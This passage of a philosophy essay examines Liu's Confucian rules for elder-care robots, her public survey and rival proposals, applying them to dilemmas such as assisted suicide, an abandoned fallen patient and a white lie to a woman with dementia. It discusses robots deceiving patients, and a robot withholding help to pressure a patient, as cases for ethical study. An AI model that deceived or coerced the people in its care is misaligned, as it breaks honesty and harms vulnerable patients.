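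Misselhorn worries more generally about robots that learn morality only from human judgements. Such learning is opaque, so it is hard to tell when a robot has learned enough or how it will behave later, which puts the people it looks after at risk. She prefers to start with a framework of moral values and let the robot adapt it to particular contexts, which is also Liu's plan. The survey could therefore be a useful supplement to the seven rules even if it fails as a complete moral education for a robot.

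Defenders of human-in-the-loop ethics would combine a small number of careful human labels with a large amount of unlabelled data. The machine labels most of the data, people correct its labels, and the process repeats until people agree with the labels and with each other. Reaching agreement could take a long time on an issue such as assisted suicide.

The evidence for this method is good but comes mostly from other kinds of problem. In 2019 researchers introduced MixMatch, which reduced the error rate on a standard set of small pictures from 38% to 11% with only 250 labelled examples. A system for diagnosing pancreatic cancer was also more accurate when it used human judgement in this way. But what a picture shows and whether a patient has cancer are facts that don't depend on what the people labelling the data think. Nobody has a set of known correct answers about whether a robot should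 lie to its owner, so a system's error on that question can't be measured in the same way.

The same defenders accept a limit that Liu does not mention in her survey. They think no ethics applies to every situation, so a system of this kind can be used only locally, for the group and the kind of situation that supplied its rules. They would also begin with strict prohibitions, such as those on injury and fraud, because ideas like happiness and fairness are too hard to measure. Liu might welcome starting with prohibitions, since her reading of reciprocity also starts from what people do not want. The limit to local use is harder for her to accept, because she offers one set of virtues for robots everywhere.

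### Letting the patient decide

Another project at the Florence conference reduced the local group to the individual patient. Oliver Bendel and Marc Heimann presented CARE-MOMO, a "morality module" for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Their paper directly follows Liu's in the proceedings. According to Robophilosophy's *The CARE-MOMO in Florence* (2022), patients use sliders on a display to set how they want the robot to treat them. The module is meant to support patients' autonomy and ensure their well-being. Bendel and Heimann built a prototype, so their robot was closer to use than Liu's.

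With sliders, nobody has to guess what a typical patient would want. A woman who hates being reminded about her tablets can say so, even if 90% of the public thinks reminders are a good idea. But she can adjust only the settings the designers included, and she may not be able to use the sliders if she has severe dementia. She may also want help that the robot should refuse and no sensible manufacturer would offer, such as assisted suicide.

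Misselhorn goes further and proposes a robot that acts as a "moral avatar", a flexible extension of its user's own moral character. Liu thinks this gives the user too much influence, because a robot that extends a selfish man's character will be selfish too. Her rule CR7 requires the robot to refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in people. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting public judgements set the limits and each patient adjust the robot within them. This would protect the woman who hates reminders from the majority on small matters, while leaving questions of life and death to wider agreement.

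### Popular opinion and superior virtue

Even if public judgement has only a limited role, it matters whose judgement it is. Liu announced the survey on a blog about Chinese philosophy and asked readers to share it on social media and with their students, friends and family. People who read such a blog, or study with someone who does, are probably younger and better educated than most people who need a care robot. The Moral Machine had a similar bias despite its large number of participants, since most of its visitors were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college.

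People who need care may also see robots differently. In an experiment that described situations in nursing homes, participants who did not need care expected to feel much worse with a robot than with a human carer. For those who already needed care, the type of carer made no difference to their expected well-being. The experiment was about comfort, not moral dilemmas, but it gives Liu a reason to survey people who need care. She could do so by adding one question and visiting a few care homes.

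Even a representative sample would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the survey's aim conflicts with Liu's 2023 chapter. According to the survey's website, the hope is to train robots to "act and think like humans do". In the chapter, Liu calls Confucian ethics "moral elitist" because it aims to cultivate people who stand above the masses. Liu argues that we cannot manufacture superior people but can design superior robots, and that we should not copy our own moral failings into them.

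These aims appear to conflict. Liu meant her databank to record the conduct of virtuous people, but anyone can answer the survey, and its consent form states that no answer is the "right" one. Confucius did not trust popularity as a test of virtue. In the *Analects*, a disciple asks about a man whom everyone in his village likes, and Confucius replies that this is not enough and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones did not.

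Liu has a good reply, though. Liu announced the survey as a way to learn how people rank virtues that conflict. The virtues themselves come from the Confucian texts, so the public helps to rank them but does not have to decide what counts as a virtue. A scholar of the *Analects* has no special authority on whether a robot should tell a frightened patient the whole truth.

The survey suits this purpose better than it suits a general moral education. Fifteen cases of one conflict could show where people's priorities change. For example, people might let a robot tell a white lie to comfort its owner but not lie to cover up the owner's crime. Liu could then teach the robot when honesty should give way, which is more in the spirit of righteousness than a fixed ranking.

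But the survey does not always test the virtues in Liu's theory. Its introduction to the honesty scenarios describes a conflict between honesty and loyalty, then asks whether a robot should obey a master who wants the truth covered up. This is loyalty to a person, while the loyalty in her theory is to a role. Respondents who put honesty first may be rejecting only obedience, so their answers give her little reason to move CR1 down the list.

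The reply also gives the public more power than it first appears to. The ranking matters only when the virtues conflict, but then it decides what the robot does. The majority therefore decides the hard cases, where Liu most wants the robot to be better than the majority. The robot also could not correct a bad ranking itself. Misselhorn compares such machines to people at the conventional stage of moral development, who follow the norms they have received without questioning them.

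Liu could give more weight to respondents who show good judgement. The survey already identifies health professionals, who have seen patients in situations like these. But experience does not guarantee virtue, and a tired nurse may be too ready to sedate a difficult patient. Liu might do better to ask respondents for their reasons as well as their answers. She could then reject an answer based on prejudice or misunderstanding, even if most people gave it, and keep a minority answer supported by better reasons. This would require her to use her own moral judgement, which is consistent with her moral elitism.

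## How the rules handle elder-care dilemmas

Liu does not discuss the survey's cases in her chapter on the seven rules. She makes one remark there about euthanasia, but otherwise readers have to apply the rules themselves to work out what her robot would do.

### A man who asks to die

The survey form from California State University, Fullerton begins with a healthy 92-year-old man who has no close relatives and asks his care robot to help him end his life.

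CR1, the rule that puts the robot's role first, decides this case. Liu herself writes that a health-care robot should not judge whether a patient's life is worth keeping or help a patient who wants euthanasia. But in her survey she leaves the question open by asking whether the robot may "bend the rules". If most respondents said that it may, she would have to choose between their answer and the position in her chapter.

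Liu does not apply the other rules to the request, but they mostly support a refusal. CR2 forbids the robot to bring about what people least want if it has another option, and death is among the things most people least want. This man may want to go on living even less, but CR2 restricts what a robot does to people, and a robot that declines to help has done nothing to him. CR4, the rule about flexibility, cannot override CR1 even for someone in worse health, such as the woman with terminal cancer in the survey's next case, because Liu says that no decision a robot makes in special circumstances may violate the duty of its role.

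That duty continues after the refusal. A good nurse who heard this request from a healthy man with no family would take it seriously, stay with him and get help, because loneliness or depression may be behind it and people can recover from both. A robot in a nurse's role should do the same. It should call his doctor or a crisis service and tell the man it is doing so, to satisfy the rule about trustworthiness (CR3).

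The verdict depends on Liu's view of what health care includes. In a country that permits assisted dying, a clinic could make it part of a robot's assigned role, and CR1 would no longer forbid it. Liu would probably reply that nobody should give a robot such a role, but none of her seven rules limits the roles people may assign.

### A fall in the night

Another case in the survey concerns a frail 94-year-old woman with a sharp mind and a vicious temper. Several carers have left because of her verbal abuse, and her children cannot stand living with her, so they have bought a robot to look after her and alert them to emergencies. One night she falls in the bathroom and hits her head. The robot finds her unconscious but breathing and notifies the children, who tell it to leave her alone and let nature take its course.

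In the survey, Liu speaks of loyalty to a "master" whose commands a robot must obey, but she does not say who the master is in this case. The children own the robot, but their mother lives with it and presumably gives it its daily instructions. If the children are its masters, it must obey them and leave her on the floor. If the mother is its master, it has no order to follow and must guess that she would want an ambulance.

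In the chapter, Liu defines loyalty as faithfulness to a role, which makes the case much easier. The robot's role is to look after the woman, so CR1 requires it to call for help whatever her children say. It can still treat them as a loyal minister treats his ruler, by telling them what it is about to do and why.

The children could reply that the robot has filled the role they assigned it, which was to do the housework, keep their mother company and report emergencies to them. To reject this reply, Liu has to extend to robots her claim that a person's social role is also a "moral assignment". A carer still has a duty to get help for an injured patient even if the person paying for the care would prefer otherwise.

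CR2 is of limited help because it does not mention harm that a robot merely fails to prevent. Asimov's first law, which Liu rejects, covers the case because it also forbids harm through inaction. Liu's general preference for inaction does not rule out calling an ambulance, since it applies only when acting and not acting would both do harm, and the call harms nobody.

CR7 partly supports a duty to call, because it requires a robot to refuse to assist immoral projects and the children's plan works only if the robot keeps quiet. Liu's wording lets CR1 and CR2 override the duty to help people improve, but not the duty to refuse. Still, a robot could refuse to take part and then do nothing, so the duty to call has to come from its role. Manufacturers could settle the matter by making emergency care a part of every care robot's role that no owner can remove.

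### A white lie

The survey from California State University, Fullerton also covers white lies that would spare the robot's master distress. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) presented 169 people with such a case in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but she cannot remember this. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

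Participants' average approval of this answer was 22.7 on a scale from −100 to 100, though opinions varied widely. Since 93 of the 169 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, some of those who approved probably knew the answer was a lie. When Rosero's team asked how they would justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm, 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings, and 10 thought nothing could justify it.

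If we apply Liu's rules to Maria, CR3 and CR2 conflict. CR3 requires the robot to be trustworthy, while CR2 forbids it from making her grieve anew every time she asks. The robot has to use CR4 to choose between them. Liu allows that a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice, and she quotes a disciple of Confucius who said that trustworthiness must accord with righteousness, the virtue behind CR4. The lie is therefore permissible if it is the most appropriate thing to say.

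The lie may not be defensible, because the robot has other options. It could tell the woman that she must miss her husband and ask how they met, which would not deceive her or hurt her much. Telling her that he will be home soon might leave her waiting at the window all evening. If she became frantic and nothing else calmed her, the lie would be easier to defend. The robot should then record what it told her, so that her family and nurses can still trust what it tells them.

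The same rules should give a different answer for an old man of sound mind who asks whether his test results are bad. A lie would spare him an evening's distress, but he would also lose time to choose a treatment or send for his son. If the son ordered the robot to say that the results were fine, a robot loyal to its owner might have to obey, but one loyal to its role would lie only if the father's care required it, and it does not in this case.

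### Why Liu leaves out filial piety

Liu leaves filial piety out of her rules, although two of these cases involve sons or daughters who fall short of it. She admits that nobody can discuss Confucian ethics without this virtue, but argues that it belongs to the natural human family. A robot does not acquire parents by joining a household, even if the household treats it as a child. Liu adds that her rules already include the useful parts of filial piety, such as loyalty, humility and respectfulness.

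Liu also thinks a robot with filial piety would be dangerous. It would need someone to be devoted to, most likely its designer or owner, and she fears that such an exclusive relationship could threaten human society. The case of the woman on the bathroom floor shows the danger on a small scale, because a robot devoted to the people who bought it would have left her there.

This is a good argument against giving a robot filial piety of its own. But the patient's children still have filial duties, and a robot can make those duties easier or harder to fulfil. Several other Confucian writers on care robots start from them.

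### Correcting one's elders

Alexis Elder (2023), in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, uses filial piety to ask what a robot should do when an old person behaves badly. One of the main examples comes from Draper and Sorell, who discussed it in 2014 with groups of older people and carers. Nina, aged 70, has been irritable since a stroke two years ago. She shouts at her daughter, who has come to dread visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, yet she is usually polite to her friends. Her robot will not help her until she says please and thank you. Nina is furious and wants someone to reprogram it.

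Many participants, especially the older ones, took Nina's side. They said she could not help being rude and that the robot should respect her autonomy. Draper and Sorell replied that if she cannot control her rudeness, it is not an expression of her autonomy. They defended the robot's behaviour as part of her rehabilitation, since she will need to get on with people again.

Elder thinks this defence covers too few patients. Someone in a hospice may never return to wider society, and someone with a poor memory may not learn better manners. The harm to Nina's relationship with her daughter matters in either case, because living well includes being a good mother to a daughter who can bear to visit.

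Elder finds support in the story of Shun, a legendary king whose parents were cruel to him. Shun married without asking their permission because he knew his father would refuse. According to Mencius, giving up marriage would have made Shun bitter towards them. He disobeyed partly to go on loving them. Xunzi, too, listed three situations in which a filial child should disobey: when obedience would endanger the parents, disgrace them, or lead to the life of a beast. Confucian texts also give children a duty to remonstrate, which means telling their parents, in a low voice and with a pleasant face, that they are doing wrong.

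A robot can sometimes take over the part of elder care that does the most damage to a family. Elder suggests it might say "that's not nice!" when a patient insults a carer. It might also remind the patient to take her medicine and keep a log for her doctors, so that her daughter doesn't have to fight with her about it every morning. Elder does not want one system for everybody, because a daughter's gentle word may work better than a machine's.

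Liu can accept much of this. Elder uses filial piety to guide designers and families and does not ask the robot to be anyone's child, so Liu's reasons for excluding the virtue don't apply. They disagree mainly about correcting people who have not asked for it. Under CR7, a robot does not decide for itself what would be good for a person, and Nina has not asked to become more polite. Liu's best answer is that the daughter may ask instead. If she wants to be a more patient daughter, CR7 allows the robot to help her, for example by taking over the arguments about medicine.

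This would not justify making Nina say please before the robot brings her a glass of water. A robot whose first duty is to care for her should not use her needs to pressure her. Liu's rule seems too strict, though, if it forbids the robot from mildly objecting when she shouts at a cleaner.

### Robots that rebuke

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, want robots to go further and openly blame people for immoral requests, even when this is impolite. They worry that a robot that doesn't object may weaken people's morals. In their earlier experiments, someone told a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers, and the robot only asked which one. After reading or watching the exchange, people found destroying a computer more acceptable than they had before.

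They argue from Confucianism that a good friend cares what sort of person you are becoming, and they think an elder-care robot may develop a relationship somewhat like friendship with its user. A rebuke can awaken a sense of shame, and Mencius held that righteousness grows from shame. The robot should rebuke a person before the wrong is done, and only if the rebuke is likely to make the person reflect. If a grandson asks the robot to fetch his grandfather's bank card, it should object when he asks, not after the money has gone.

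Zhu and colleagues draw on an early version of Liu's rules, which had three principles instead of seven. They read what is now CR7 as giving robots a role in people's moral development. But under that rule the robot helps only when asked, and few people ask to be rebuked. Zhu and colleagues also concede that Confucians might not encourage a son to rebuke his father, so a robot that an old man treats like a son would have to be careful about rebuking him.

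Several members of the group then tested whether people listen to a robot's moral advice. In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues analysed results from 199 people in the United States who took part online in 2021. Each rolled a virtual die in private and reported the first number. A one earned 10 cents, each higher number up to five earned 20 cents more, and a six earned nothing. A small humanoid robot explained on video that cheating would leave less money for the next participant.

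Before participants rolled the die, the robot told one group that cheating was morally wrong and another that cheating would make them cheaters. It gave a third group the Confucian version, that a good member of their community of online workers would not cheat at the others' expense. A control group heard no advice. The researchers could not see who lied, but a fair die should land on five about 17% of the time.

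| Advice from the robot | Participants who reported a five |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Cheating is wrong | 38% |
| Cheating makes you a cheater | 48% |
| A good community member would not cheat | 43% |

People evidently cheated in every group. None of the differences from the control group was statistically significant, so the results don't show that the advice helped or did harm. A short video from an unfamiliar robot is also a poor substitute for a robot that someone has lived with for years.

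Later results are mixed. In a follow-up, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that the Confucian advice reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the robot's advice did. De Visser, Tossell and colleagues also found no evidence across three studies that a robot's advice made people more honest. But in a laboratory experiment on generosity, students donated more lottery tickets to a university charity event after a robot gave them Confucian advice than after it appealed to moral rules.

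These findings fit Liu's view better than that of Zhu's group. CR7 requires a robot to refuse to help with wrongdoing, and a refusal can work even if nobody takes the robot's opinions seriously, because the grandson still does not get the card. Zhu and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a robot's refusals and signs of distress persuaded people to abandon questionable orders. The findings also give Elder a reason to leave most of the remonstrating to daughters.

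### Whether a robot can take the family's place

Wheeler (2022), in *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare*, questions the assumption behind all these proposals that the robot should be in the house at all. Defenders of care robots usually argue from utilitarianism, rights, or the capabilities a person needs for a good life. Wheeler argues that none of the existing arguments justifies using the robots on Confucian grounds. Confucianism is not against technology, however, and he proposes a three-part protocol for care institutions considering robots for patients and families who follow a Confucian way of life.

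Liu could adopt such a protocol without changing her rules, because it covers whether to bring in a robot, while her rules cover what the robot does afterwards. But Wheeler has identified a gap in the rules. The 94-year-old woman's children bought a machine so that they could stay away from her, and CR1 to CR7 don't address whether they should have.

*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* (2025) goes further and denies that AI designed to show emotion can replace human care. Part of the argument comes from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them. On this view, a care robot likewise only simulates feeling. It has no virtuous character and cannot share an old person's emotions as a relative can. Patients may nevertheless come to treat it as a person, which makes them easier to manipulate. Families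 may also feel less responsible for giving care if robots provide it.

Liu grants that robots lack human feelings, and she can also grant that they cannot replace a daughter. An old man values his daughter's patience partly because she came even though she was tired. The objection applies more strongly to Liu's proposal to give robots substitute emotions. Rosero's team asked a separate group about a robot that complained, while helping to carry a couch, that it would be sore the next day. The group's average approval was −39.3. Liu's robot could avoid that kind of deception by acting on its substitute for compassion without claiming to feel compassion.

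The worry about families is harder to answer because it does not depend on how well the robot behaves. A robot that cared perfectly for the woman of 94 would give her children even less reason to visit. Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, are more hopeful. They distinguish three levels of robotic care and match them largely to the traditional filial duties of supporting, pleasing and respecting one's parents. A robot can plainly help with support. Confucius cared most about respect, and he complained that people thought themselves filial for feeding their parents when they also fed their dogs and horses.

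Liu's best answer is to use CR1 to define the robot's role as helping the family provide care, so that it lifts the parent and keeps watch at night but leaves visiting to the family. This would keep a willing son involved, but the robot could do little about an unwilling one, since CR7 would let it remind him of his duty to his mother only if he had asked to be reminded.
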